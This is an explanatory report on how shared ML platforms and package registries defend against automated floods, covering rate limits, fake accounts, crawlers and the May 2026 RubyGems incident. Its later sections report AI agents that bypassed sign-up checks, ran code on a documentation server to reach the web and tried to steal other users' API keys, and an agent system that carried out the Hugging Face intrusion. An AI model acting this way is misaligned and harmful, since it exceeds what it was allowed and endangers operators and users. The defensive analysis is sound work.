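# Defending model hubs, package registries and AI APIs against high-volume automated attacks

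## What shared ML platforms are and how they are flooded

Model hubs, package registries and AI APIs are online services where developers share software and machine-learning models or pay to use them. Opening an account usually takes minutes, and a program can use the account as freely as a person can. In a high-volume automated attack, software floods the service with so many new accounts, files or requests that the operator's machines or staff cannot keep up, or that a few harmful items go unnoticed among thousands.

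### Three kinds of platform

A model hub is a site where anyone can publish and download machine-learning models, datasets and demo applications. The best known is Hugging Face. It had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). To use a model, a developer typically names it in a line or two of Python, and a library downloads the model's files from the hub and loads them into memory.

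A package registry is a public index from which software tools install code libraries. Examples are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and RubyGems for Ruby. When a developer types a command to install a library, the installer also fetches every other library it depends on, so a developer who asked for one package may run code from many strangers. Modern applications often have hundreds of dependencies, according to *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a statement by the Open Source Security Foundation and a group of registries.

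An API provider, such as Anthropic with its Claude models, sells access to its AI models over the internet. For example, a shop's customer-service program sends a customer's question to the provider and gets an answer back, and the shop pays by the amount of text processed. The model stays on the provider's servers, but an abuser can take computing time and answers, and the answers are quite valuable.

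### Why they are open, and what follows from it

Openness is the purpose of hubs and registries. Hugging Face's stated reason is that no single company will be able to "solve AI" alone, and the registries behind the OpenSSF statement describe their mission as keeping access open and free for individuals. API providers have a commercial reason for openness, since a developer who has to wait a week for an identity check can try a competitor.

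All three therefore offer free or cheap accounts. They also automatically process what users submit. A registry's servers unpack each uploaded archive and index its description, and a hub's servers open each dataset, before anyone has looked at the file, so attackers can target the processing machines themselves. In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines preparing datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

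Users add a further weakness because they run what they download. Anyone who installs a package eventually executes someone else's code, and some model files can also contain code. This weakness applies less directly to API providers, whose customers download only answers, although many of those customers run code that a model wrote.

Package registries receive too many uploads for staff to check each one before it is published. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files and 130,000 new projects over the year, or more than 10,000 files and about 350 projects a day. According to OpenSSF, new projects had risen to nearly 900 a day by May 2026. Small paid teams and unpaid volunteers run these registries, largely on donations.

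Most models on a hub also get little scrutiny from users. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads, according to the company's survey of its own site (Hugging Face, 2026). Few people are likely to notice a malicious model among those that are rarely downloaded. A malicious change to one of the top 200 would reach a very large audience at once.

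### What the floods exhaust

It helps to sort high-volume abuse by what runs out, since a cap on uploads does nothing for a registry whose reviewers are overwhelmed.

- Sign-ups: in May 2026 RubyGems stopped accepting new users after bot accounts had pushed hundreds of junk packages, and planned to stay closed until it could tighten its limits on account creation, as SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported.
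- Uploads: during the same incident AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages in two days, by the count of Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*.
- Downloads: build systems, dependency scanners and short-lived containers pull down enormous amounts of package data, a complaint from the registries that LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free* quotes.
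- Paid queries: in a distillation campaign, one party queries another company's model en masse in order to train a model of its own on the answers.
- Staff attention: PyPI's team processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, on top of 2,221 account recoveries.

A single incident can do several of these at once, and mass sign-ups are usually a means to one of the others.

Unlike other floods, heavy download traffic often involves no attacker. It comes from companies whose build systems fetch the same files again on every run. OpenSSF expects the registries to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026. The Rust Foundation (2026), which supports the programming language Rust and its registry, gave close to 10 trillion for 2025 in an announcement published the same day, so the number is best read as an order of magnitude. Either figure works out to more than a billion downloads an hour, and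 the registries have to pay for the bandwidth.

Staff attention is probably the scarcest of the five. PyPI's two thousand reports a year come to only five or six a day, and its staff dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. That is fast for a small team, but it leaves little spare capacity. If junk packages or worthless reports increased tenfold, a report of a real malicious package would wait longer, and people would keep installing the package in the meantime. The Rust Foundation lists the volume of security reports among the pressures that are rising sharply, along with bot traffic, automated publishing and outright abuse.

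Heavy automated traffic can be legitimate. Hugging Face publishes monthly figures on the coding agents that use its hub, such as Claude Code and Codex, which had made tens of millions of requests by mid-2026. In May, Cursor's command-line agent accounted for 15% of the agent requests but only 7% of the users, which looks like a small group running heavy but legitimate jobs. Agent labels don't help much in distinguishing legitimate traffic from abuse, because each agent's software declares its own name, and in June about 38% of the requests carried a label that matched no registered tool.

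### Three families of defence

A rate limit caps how many requests, uploads or sign-ups one account or network address may make in a given time. Provenance is checkable evidence of who produced a file, from which source and by which build process. Abuse detection examines content or behaviour for signs of harm, using anything from malware scanners to human reviewers.

Much confusion comes from expecting one of these defenses to solve a problem that a different one addresses. No sensible rate limit will stop a poisoned release of a popular library, because the release is a single upload. Malware can have valid provenance if an attacker has taken over the publisher's build process. Only 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 carried an attestation, which is a signed statement of provenance attached to the file, so refusing all other uploads would have turned away most honest publishers.

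Detection addresses harm directly, but it can miss harmful activity and block legitimate activity. Hugging Face's staff ran into the second problem during the July intrusion, when they tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial AI models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines.

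Operators combine these defences. In 2025, PyPI began flagging new projects whose names look like misspellings of existing ones and barred registrations from certain internet domains that had been a source of spam.

### Sybil accounts

Most rate limits apply per account, so one party can get around them by running many accounts that each look like a separate user. These are called Sybil accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analyzes how far a computer system can guard against them when no trusted authority vouches for identities.

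The only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are distinct, Douceur reasoned, is to do something that one of them could not do alone. Suppose a system sets each newcomer a task that uses up all the resources of the weakest honest participant. Let ρ be the attacker's resources divided by that participant's. The attacker can then pass as g identities, where

g = ⌊ρ⌋,

that is, ρ rounded down. An attacker with a thousand times the resources gets a thousand identities. And this is the favourable case, because it assumes that everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers take it one after another, the attacker finishes one test, frees the resources and uses them again for the next, and the number of false identities has no upper bound. Websites, of course, register people one after another.

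The proof concerns networks without a central authority. A registry or an API provider is a central authority, and could in principle demand a passport from everyone. If it asks only for a working email address or phone number, it relies on the authority of the email service or the phone company. Douceur warned about this kind of implicit reliance because it makes the system's security depend on somebody else's procedures.

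Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that, over the year to July 2025, getting a fake account past a text-message check cost an average of $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one. The average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia. The researchers put these higher prices down to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

A thousand verified accounts cost about $260 at the American price. If the platform allows each account 100 requests an hour, the attacker can make 100,000 requests an hour for as long as the accounts survive. A per-account limit therefore does little to stop an attacker unless new accounts are expensive, and a flaw in the sign-up process can make them almost free. Kitts and colleagues report that the agents at RubyGems got around its email confirmation to create accounts in bulk. Operators can respond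 by demanding more proof at sign-up, or by looking for accounts that behave alike and capping them as a group. Demanding more proof also keeps out some of the honest newcomers an open platform is meant to serve.

### Access tokens

An attacker may not need new accounts, because a program can act as an existing account by using its access token, a secret string. The account's owner creates the token in the account settings and gives it to the program, which sends it with each request in place of a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes tokens that can only read, tokens that can also write, and "fine-grained" tokens restricted to particular models or organisations. Developers use the same tokens to call models through an API.

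Anyone who gets hold of a token can do whatever it permits until the owner cancels it. Sign-up checks don't stop the thief, because the account behind the token has already passed them. The thief also inherits the account's reputation and rate limits. Because downloads are so concentrated, a write token for one of the most popular models could be more useful to an attacker than any number of new accounts. PyPI's incidents in 2025 included a campaign to extract tokens from automated build jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agents at RubyGems tried to obtain users' API keys through a flaw in the server, but Kitts and colleagues do not know whether they succeeded.

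The standard advice is to limit the damage a stolen token can do. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application, so that one can be cancelled without breaking the others, and fine-grained tokens for anything in production. Trusted publishing goes further and replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential that the registry issues to an identified build workflow. Hugging Face also lets anyone who finds a leaked token submit it for immediate cancellation. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token was real, so a thief cannot use it to test a stolen token.

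### Scripted bots and AI agents

That uniform reply matters more now that some clients are AI agents that can read it. A scripted bot carries out a fixed sequence of steps, so if the operator adds a new check to the sign-up page, the bot keeps failing in the same way until its author rewrites the script. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a shell or a browser. When a request fails, the error message becomes part of the text from which the model works out its next step, which may be a different approach. Each step takes more compute than a line of script because a model has to run, but nobody has to rewrite anything after a failure.

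An attack by an agent swarm can be hard to tell apart from one run by an ordinary script. Kitts and colleagues ran some of the RubyGems packages through a detector of AI-written text, which rated them as entirely machine-written. They count this as evidence of an agent swarm, but it is weaker than it looks, since a person could have had a model write the packages and then uploaded them with a script.

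Five of the package names each contain the name or abbreviation of a different version-control tool and end in what appears to be a clock time. The times span 33 seconds. An agent trying one route after another could have produced these names, but so could a simple loop.

In July, Hugging Face had much fuller evidence in a log of more than 17,000 events, which were spread across many short-lived computing environments and mixed with decoy activity. Its staff concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion.

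Platforms write detailed error messages because developers need to know what went wrong, but an attacking agent can also use a message such as "this address has already been used" to work out what to change. Vaguer messages would slow that agent down somewhat, but they would also slow down legitimate coding agents, which rely on the same messages to correct their mistakes.

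## Limits on downloads and crawling: Hugging Face Hub and Maven Central

A rate limit is usually a platform's first defence against heavy traffic, because a server can count requests without knowing who sends them or why. Counting methods differ mostly in how large a burst they allow.

### How a rate limiter counts

With a fixed-window limit of 1,000 requests every five minutes, the server divides time into five-minute blocks and counts each client's requests. It refuses any beyond 1,000 and resets the count to zero when the next block starts. This takes very little memory, but it allows bursts above the intended rate around the boundary between blocks. If a block ends at 12:05:00, a client can send 1,000 requests at 12:04:59 and another 1,000 at 12:05:01 without exceeding the limit in either block, and the server has to handle 2,000 requests in about two seconds.

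A sliding window prevents this by always counting requests from the last five minutes. The server stores a timestamp for every request it accepts. When a new request arrives, it discards timestamps more than 300 seconds old and counts the rest. At 12:05:01 it finds 1,000 recent requests and refuses the second burst. This takes more memory, since the server may have to store 1,000 timestamps per client, while the fixed window needed one number. A common compromise stores only the counts for the current and previous blocks, and weights the previous count by the share of that block that still falls within the last five minutes. One minute into a new block that share is four-fifths, so a client that used its whole allowance in the old block can make 200 requests.

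The token bucket works differently. Each client has an imaginary bucket that holds at most B tokens, and the server adds r tokens per second until the bucket is full. A request passes if a token is left, and uses it up. The server doesn't need a running clock for this. It stores the number of tokens and the time of the last request, and works out the refill when the next request comes in:

tokens now = min(B, tokens before + r × seconds elapsed).

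A token bucket lets through at most B + rT of a client's requests in any T seconds, so the operator can set the burst size (B) and the long-run rate (r) separately. If B is 100 and r is 1,000/300, or about 3.3 tokens a second, only the first 100 of the 1,000 requests sent at 12:04:59 pass. Two seconds later the bucket has refilled to six tokens, so six requests of the second burst pass. A client that spaces its requests evenly can still make 1,000 every five minutes.

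### The limits on the Hugging Face Hub

According to Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits*, the company limits requests over fixed five-minute windows, and it presents the bursts this allows as a convenience for developers. It counts three types of request separately: API calls (such as searching for models or creating repositories), file downloads, and web page views. Downloads have the highest limits because the company has optimised its servers for them, and page views have the lowest because it assumes a human is making them.

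| Plan | Interface calls per 5 minutes | File downloads per 5 minutes | Web pages per 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login, per network address | 500 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Free account | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| PRO | 2,500 | 12,000 | 400 |
| Team; Academia Hub | 3,000 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Enterprise | 6,000 | 50,000 | 600 |
| Enterprise Plus | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Enterprise Plus, higher limits enabled | 100,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |

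To get the limits in the last row, an organisation must list the network addresses its traffic comes from, according to Hugging Face's *Network Security*. The company may change the limits for the two lowest tiers at any time, depending on how well its servers are running. It also limits actions such as creating repositories, committing files and posting comments, but doesn't publish those limits because they change more often.

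These limits are generous. They will stop a script stuck in a loop, but not someone willing to spread downloads over several days. A free account can make 1.44 million downloads a day, enough to fetch one file from each of the hub's 3 million models in a little over two days. The limits also apply to requests rather than bytes, so a request for a small settings file counts the same as one for a model of many gigabytes.

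Users can also multiply these allowances cheaply by adding accounts. Each member of an organisation gets the full allowance, and a Team seat costs $20 a month, according to Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans*. Four free accounts together get the same 20,000 downloads as one Team seat. The section on the distillation campaigns against Claude covers what happens when one party runs thousands of accounts.

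A client over its limit receives the standard web error 429, "Too Many Requests". Two header lines give the policy, the number of requests remaining and the number of seconds until the reset. Hugging Face's own Python library reads the number of seconds, waits that long and tries again. An abusive client can do the same, but this hardly matters because waiting for the reset keeps it within the limit.

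Hugging Face says most of the blocks happen because the user's program did not send its access token. The hub then treats the program as anonymous and counts it together with everyone else behind the same network address. Limits per address therefore hurt universities, which often put a whole campus behind a few addresses. If 200 students in a class share one address, they have 3,000 downloads between them every five minutes, or 15 each. Once they log in, each has 5,000. Logging in is therefore a fairly good answer to the objection where accounts are free, although it means giving up anonymous access.

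Limits on anonymous users depend on what counts as one address. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, a home connection commonly receives a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses, so a user could avoid a limit on each single address by switching to another. Docker, which runs a large registry of packaged applications, therefore counts the whole block as one client and allows it 100 downloads per six hours. A user in the forum thread *How does the hub handles http error 429?* got the same error from Docker and Hugging Face, concluded that Hugging Face does something similar, and turned IPv6 off to get around it.

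### Maven Central's heaviest users

Maven Central, the main registry for Java, serves downloads without a login, so its operator, the software company Sonatype, could identify users only by their network addresses. In 2024 Sonatype's technology chief, Brian Fox, found that 1% of the addresses were using 83% of the bandwidth. About 75% of the traffic came from customers of the big cloud companies, so it was largely impossible to contact the heavy users. Fox announced in Sonatype's *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons* that the registry would slow down the heaviest addresses and, in some cases, return a 429 error.

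The 83% figure is a little misleading because addresses don't correspond to individual users. One address can be the gateway for ten thousand developers, and one company can use thousands of addresses. Sonatype ran into the second case within a year. *Beyond IPs* describes organisations that downloaded the same component more than half a million times a month, and did so for thousands of components. The requests were spread over hundreds or thousands of addresses, which meant each address could stay under its limit. Sonatype responded by mapping addresses to organisations and limiting each organisation as a whole. Operators similarly cap Sybil accounts as a group, but many of these companies weren't trying to hide anything. The repeat downloads were also unnecessary, since a published file on Maven Central never changes.

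Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* sets out the current rules, which apply to the top few percent of traffic. Sonatype plans to lower the thresholds over time. The first blocks are short, but they get longer, up to 30 days, if the heavy use continues. Attempts at evasion can bring a long or permanent block immediately. Sonatype says many organisations had been getting short blocks for some time and did nothing until the blocks became disruptive.

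Throttling doesn't seem to have made the load less concentrated. *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026) quotes Fox as saying in early 2026 that less than 1% of addresses accounted for 82% of consumption, and three cloud companies for 80% of traffic. This is weak evidence that the limits failed, because total load could have fallen or grown more slowly while those shares stayed the same.

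Better evidence comes from Bitrise, a company that runs automated builds for makers of mobile apps and got blocked. It began to receive 429 errors in late April 2026, and some of its customers' builds failed for several days. Bitrise was already preparing a cache and deployed it immediately. The cache fetches each file from Maven Central once and serves every later build from a stored copy. Bitrise's *Open source registries are changing* reports that requests to the registry fell by 98.9% and the volume of data by a factor of 2,000. Nearly all of the traffic had been repeat downloads. Builds also got faster, with the median time for Bitrise's sample Android app falling by 38 seconds.

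Sonatype sells this kind of cache, so it also benefits from advising people to install one, but the advice seems sound based on Bitrise's numbers.

The blocks also hit people who had done nothing unusual. Customers of CircleCI, another build service, saw their jobs fail because they shared addresses with other users. CircleCI's *Investigating — Build failures for jobs pulling dependencies from Maven Central* reports that Sonatype exempted CircleCI's dedicated addresses and temporarily stopped blocking new ones automatically. CircleCI later offered its customers a cache. A small team on a shared address has less leverage. Sonatype's *I think I am being grouped with other traffic* tells such users to ask whoever controls the address to investigate, and admits that they may be unable to see the traffic that got them blocked. This leaves them dependent on a provider that may not act quickly.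 The argument for the policy is that only the provider can install a cache for everyone, and the Bitrise case supports this.

### Who should pay for the downloads

Registries that had served everyone freely for years began to refuse requests because of the volume of traffic. In 2025 PyPI answered 2.56 trillion requests, an average of 81,000 a second, and sent out 1.92 exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data, or about 61 gigabytes a second. The Rust registry, crates.io, is much smaller, but by the middle of 2026 it had nearly used up the 18 to 19 petabytes (millions of gigabytes) its operators had forecast for the whole year, according to Joel Marcey of the Rust Foundation.

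Marcey estimates that automated builds make around half of the requests to crates.io. The share made by AI agents is much harder to estimate. On June 5, 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI made 2.27 million of the registry's 641 million requests, or about 0.4%. Marcey believes that undeclared agents make at least ten times as many, and puts the true share between 3% and 30%.

In September 2025 eight organisations, including the operators of PyPI, Maven Central and crates.io, published a joint statement on funding, *Open infrastructure is not free*. They complained that a few donors pay for infrastructure that commercial users consume without caching, often unaware that they are using it. Some companies distribute their proprietary software through the registries, which saves them the cost of a delivery network. The organisations asked for partnerships that provide funding in proportion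 to use, tiers that keep ordinary access free but charge heavy users for more, and paid extras such as usage statistics. They set no prices and left each registry to choose.

By May 2026 the registries had formed a working group under the Linux Foundation, and OpenSSF was describing commercial users as future "paying customers". The group treats a charge per download as only part of an answer, since much of the cost of running a registry is the labour of checking packages, handling ownership disputes and responding to attacks.

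Sonatype has gone furthest, starting with publishers. It postponed its planned limits on free publishing to October 1, 2026, after hearing from many of the people affected (Sonatype, *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro*, 2026). From that date, it requires a paid subscription from organisations that exceed the free thresholds without an exemption, and from anyone who publishes commercial files, whatever their volume. Ordinary community publishing stays free. PyPI has also introduced a form of tiering. In October it doubled the default storage limits for projects that belong to a registered organisation (Nesbitt, *This Week in Package Management*, 2026).

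Some people object to any charge for using a commons. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* compares these deals to enclosure, in which landowners fenced off shared fields for private gain. The comparison has some force if a volunteer-written resource starts to depend on its largest customers, but it is weaker if everyone else keeps the same free access, which the registries have promised individuals.

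### Crawlers

Wikimedia's deals concern crawlers, programs that copy websites page by page, often to collect training data for language models. While build servers request the same popular files repeatedly, a crawler requests every page once, including pages that no person has opened in years, which makes it surprisingly expensive to serve.

Websites keep copies of popular pages in a cache, which can answer requests with very little work. Pages that nobody has requested recently have to come from the main servers. The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported the foundation's finding that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic (The Signpost, April 2025). *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which researchers mixed AI traffic into the load on a caching server. The rate of requests that the cache could not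 answer doubled when AI traffic reached a quarter of the total, and tripled when all the traffic was from AI. Caching is therefore a poor defence against crawlers, although it nearly eliminated the load from Bitrise.

The most detailed recent account is *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026). Konstantin Ryabitsev helps run kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux kernel. Anyone can copy the code's full history of about 1.48 million commits, or recorded changes, with one command, but the crawlers request each commit as a web page. Because the site also hosts 922 variants of the code with mostly the same history, the crawlers can find well over a billion addresses that lead to the same 1.48 million commits.

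The site gets about 6 million such requests a day. Turning commits into web pages for crawlers fully occupies 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores, which is more than all legitimate use takes. Ryabitsev estimates that about 2% of the traffic is legitimate, "with a bunch of generous assumptions". Badly designed build systems bring the site down more often than crawlers do, when twenty machines request the same resource-intensive copy at once.

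Small sites report similar proportions of bot traffic but have far less capacity to handle it. The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York publishes water-quality data for its region, and *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that 80–95% of the institute's traffic comes from AI bots and crawlers. The estimate relies partly on the argument that few people on other continents want to read about water in New York State. This method is rough, but the estimate is probably not far off.

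Kernel.org tried blocking first. Early crawlers identified themselves in their requests, so the administrators could refuse them. When crawlers began posing as ordinary browsers, the administrators banned individual addresses, then whole cloud networks. Finally, the requests came from millions of home and mobile connections. App makers earn money by including software that relays strangers' traffic through the user's connection, and a smart TV may be doing this without its owner's knowledge. Each address made four or five requests and was not seen again. At that rate, 6 million requests a day would require more than a million addresses, each well below a limit like Hugging Face's 100 pages per five minutes.

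Sonatype warns that when abusers switch IP addresses aggressively, it may block whole address ranges or, in extreme cases, an entire network operator. Blocking a cloud company mostly affects other machines, but blocking a home internet provider would shut out the people the site is meant to serve.

### Making the browser work

Since counting addresses fails here, many sites now charge for entry in computing time. Such a proof-of-work challenge relies on a problem that is costly to solve and cheap to check. The best-known version for websites is a free program called Anubis. It sends the visitor's browser a string of text, and the browser has to find a number which, when added to the string, produces a suitable checksum. The checksum function, SHA-256, turns any input into what looks like a random row of hexadecimal digits, and at difficulty d the first d digits must all be zero. The browser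 can only guess. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/16ᵈ, so the expected number of guesses is

16ᵈ = 65,536 for d = 4, and 1,048,576 for d = 5.

The server needs a single calculation to check the answer.

This can work extremely well at first. On one engineer's website in June 2026, Anubis issued about 468,000 challenges in roughly six hours, and visitors solved 1,479 of them, or 0.3% (Ramblings of a Tampa engineer, 2026). The administrators of Journal.fi, a Finnish host of academic journals, reported 60–70% less traffic and no complaints from real visitors in the forum thread *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*. The lack of complaints is only partly reassuring, because a reader whose browser fails the challenge may leave without complaining.

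Kernel.org has used Anubis for longer, with worse results. At difficulty 4, the crawlers stopped for a few months, then came back and solved the challenges. The administrators raised the difficulty to 5, which worked for a few more months. The challenge now stops 66% of the requests for commits, but 33% arrive with a correct solution.

The challenges don't deter the crawlers because solving them takes roughly five cores of computing power. One core of a modern server can try perhaps 5 million numbers a second, so it solves a challenge at difficulty 5 in about a fifth of a second. The crawlers would need about five cores even if every one of their 2 million successful requests a day required its own solution. Kernel.org uses 14 to 16 cores to answer them. A phone needs a few seconds for the same challenge and gets uncomfortably warm, according to Ryabitsev. Raising the difficulty again would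 slow honest visitors with old phones the most, while companies with data centres would barely notice.

The argument for the challenge is that it only has to make a site more trouble to crawl than other sites. Figures from the engineer's website suggest that the great majority of crawlers are still crude and don't run the code in a page at all. Kernel.org may be unusual because its data, a long record of technical work that people wrote before language models existed, are worth the extra effort. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that Anubis's own documentation describes proof of work as a complement to stronger methods, such as recognising a program by the technical traits of its connection and browser.

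### Signed identities for bots

A site that challenges every visitor also blocks programs it wants to admit, such as search engine crawlers. In the six hours on the engineer's website, the rules let through about 101,000 requests without a challenge, about 60,000 of them from Google's crawler. To make such exceptions safely, a site has to verify that a visitor is Google's crawler, because any program can claim that name.

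A bot can prove who operates it with a cryptographic signature. The operator publishes a public key on its own website and keeps the matching private key secret. The bot uses the private key to sign each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so that a copied signature won't work on another site or after it expires. The site fetches the public key once and checks every signature against it. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, works along these lines. A site could then set a rate limit for each operator, wherever its requests come from, without requiring anyone to open an account.

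The weakness is that signing is voluntary. The crawlers that large AI companies run under their own names already tend to respect robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should leave alone, according to a measurement cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. Several smaller AI applications respect it less consistently. Operators who hide behind home connections have strong reasons not to sign. Signatures let a site treat well-behaved bots better, but the site still has to decide what to do with unsigned visitors, who include nearly all humans. If it admits only signed bots from companies it knows, a student with a small research crawler will have trouble getting in.

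Kernel.org has begun reducing what it offers anonymous visitors by switching off features that generate endless URLs and putting the most resource-intensive operations behind a barrier. Ryabitsev says the administrators hate this as much as the users do.

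## Floods of new packages: RubyGems in May 2026

While a crawler mostly uses up a site's computing time, a flood of new packages uses up the time of a registry's staff, who have to decide what to delete and whom to block. In May 2026 that work became too much for RubyGems, and it stopped accepting new users for four days. Four months later, researchers attributed the flood to AI agents belonging to OpenAI.

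### The flood and the freeze

News reports give different dates and numbers. The best source is the timeline by Kitts and colleagues, who worked from the packages themselves. They date the first package from an OpenAI agent to May 5 and more than 2,000 others to May 11 and 12. The News International's *OpenAI agents flood RubyGems with 2,000 junk packages* (2026) instead describes the packages as arriving in a single day. RubyGems closed registration on May 12 and described the traffic as a DDoS, an attack in which many machines overload a service with requests. The next day it reported that the spam had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. Registration reopened on May 16. Five similar packages appeared on May 26 and 27, and another 83 on June 18.

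The counts vary much more than the dates. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company Mend.io, reports 120 packages at the first alert on May 11 and tens of thousands within the next 24 hours, from thousands of accounts. RubyGems removed 500 packages, while the study counted 2,000. Some of that gap may come from repeated versions of the same package, since the security company Socket found code that raised the version number and published again. Mend.io's total is harder to reconcile with the others, but it may include uploads that RubyGems refused or erased, which researchers working from public packages could not see. The count of 2,000 is the best documented and is probably a minimum.

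Two thousand packages in two days is one every 86 seconds, which is not a heavy load for a server. PyPI received about ten times as many files a day in 2025. Sign-ups and other requests may have added to the load on RubyGems, but the packages mainly took up people's time. Reviewing 2,000 packages at five minutes each takes 167 hours, or about four weeks' work for one person. Staff can delete everything from an account at once, but they first have to be reasonably sure that the account doesn't belong to an honest newcomer.

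Reports also disagreed about the target. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Maciej Mensfeld, a product manager at Mend.io, saying the packages were "mostly targeting us". Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* took "us" to mean Mend.io. But Mensfeld is also on the RubyGems security team, and SecurityWeek named the registry as the apparent target. That reading fits better with what the packages did.

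### What the packages did

Many of the packages collected public information from the websites of three London councils: Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth. They were after meeting calendars, agendas and committee pages, which anyone with a browser can read. To get them, they used RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically produces documentation for Ruby packages. Adlam, in *RubyGems May Attack*, describes four stages:

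1. The publisher uploaded a package containing a script to RubyGems.
2. A request for the package's documentation caused RubyDoc.info to build it.
3. The build ran the script, which fetched pages from the council websites.
4. The collected pages went into another package, which went back onto RubyGems for anyone to download.

Nobody had to install anything for this to work. The July intrusion at Hugging Face relied on the same kind of weakness, where a machine that prepared datasets ran code from an upload. RubyDoc.info ran its builds inside a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, but the container had access to the internet. A build service can switch that access off, but this breaks the documentation of packages that need something from the web.

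At the time, nobody could explain why someone would go to such trouble for public information. Socket considered four possible explanations: registry spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, a scraper that used RubyGems for storage, and a deliberate test of how registries respond to abuse. The scraper explanation was closest to what OpenAI later said.

At least six of the packages tried to obtain other users' API keys, the access tokens that RubyGems issues for publishing, through a caching flaw. RubyGems delivers its pages through a network of caches. Because of a wrong setting, a cache could store the response to an older type of login, which contained the user's key, for up to an hour and give it to someone else. A thief could have used the key to publish new versions under the victim's name, but not to overwrite existing releases.

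RubyGems fixed the setting on July 9, about eight weeks after the flood, and cancelled all keys of the older type. Its investigation found no evidence that any of the attempts had succeeded. According to Adlam's summary of a code review by Ruby developer Aaron Patterson, when the script failed to find someone else's key, it used one already stored in the package. A successful upload therefore doesn't show that the script had stolen a key.

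### Whether the agents were OpenAI's

The most visible clue is that hundreds of the packages have "oai" in their names. Fifteen give "oai" as the author, and one lists a contact address that begins with "openaixyz". This alone proves little, since a prankster who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have used the same text.

A second incident provides better evidence. In May, AI agents also began editing a disused German-language wiki, which they used as a message board. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his blog that OpenAI has confirmed the agents were its own. Kitts and colleagues date the first attempted edit to May 11, the day the flood of packages began. Both the packages and the wiki agents retrieved pages through the public service r.jina.ai and used the dummy site example.com for tests. Many developers use both, so this match is fairly weak evidence.

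A stronger match is that in June the agents on RubyGems reached 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and an imitator would have had to find the wiki months before the researchers published their report on it in September. But the shared files tie the wiki more directly to the 83 packages of June 18 than to the 2,000 packages of May. The link between the June and May packages relies on similar names, tools and methods.

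Kitts and colleagues also report that agents used RubyGems packages while attacking OpenAI's internal infrastructure, including the software that stores the company's packages. If that is right, an outsider could hardly have staged this link.

Constantin reports that OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved in the May incident. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026), the company said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and retrieve public information during benign tasks. It promised to keep investigating as part of a wider review of its agents' actions during training and evaluation. Kovacs reported on the investigation on September 15 in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (2026).

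OpenAI's agents used RubyGems in May. They probably published all 2,000 packages, given how alike the packages are, but this is an inference. RubyGems says it can't establish from its own evidence whether AI agents created or published any of them. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, because the account, network address and file that a registry has don't reveal whether a person or a model was at work.

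It is also unknown why the agents went through RubyGems. They may have worked in a closed environment that could reach a package registry but not the open web. Developers often set up such environments because a program that writes code needs to install libraries. The agents would then have reached the web through the registry, using the documentation builder to fetch pages. This explanation fits OpenAI's statement that the agents used RubyGems to access the internet. Only OpenAI can confirm it, since the researchers cannot see the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked.

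"Benign" fits the task, since reading council agendas harms nobody, but it fits the method less well, because the agents also ran code on someone else's server and tried to take other people's keys. Some of the files were called hack.rb and exploit.rb, and a comment in one package describes it as a "malicious crawler". These labels suggest that the model that wrote the code had at least classed it as an attack, though a model may also use a name like exploit.rb because similar code in its training data has one.

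According to Willison's summary of the study, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its part in the flood before the study came out. He sees two possible explanations, both bad. Either the company could not find the activity in its own logs, even after the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, or it found the activity and kept quiet. Either way, the registry's staff went four months without knowing who had flooded them or why, and had to choose their defences without that knowledge.

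### Two floods without known AI agents

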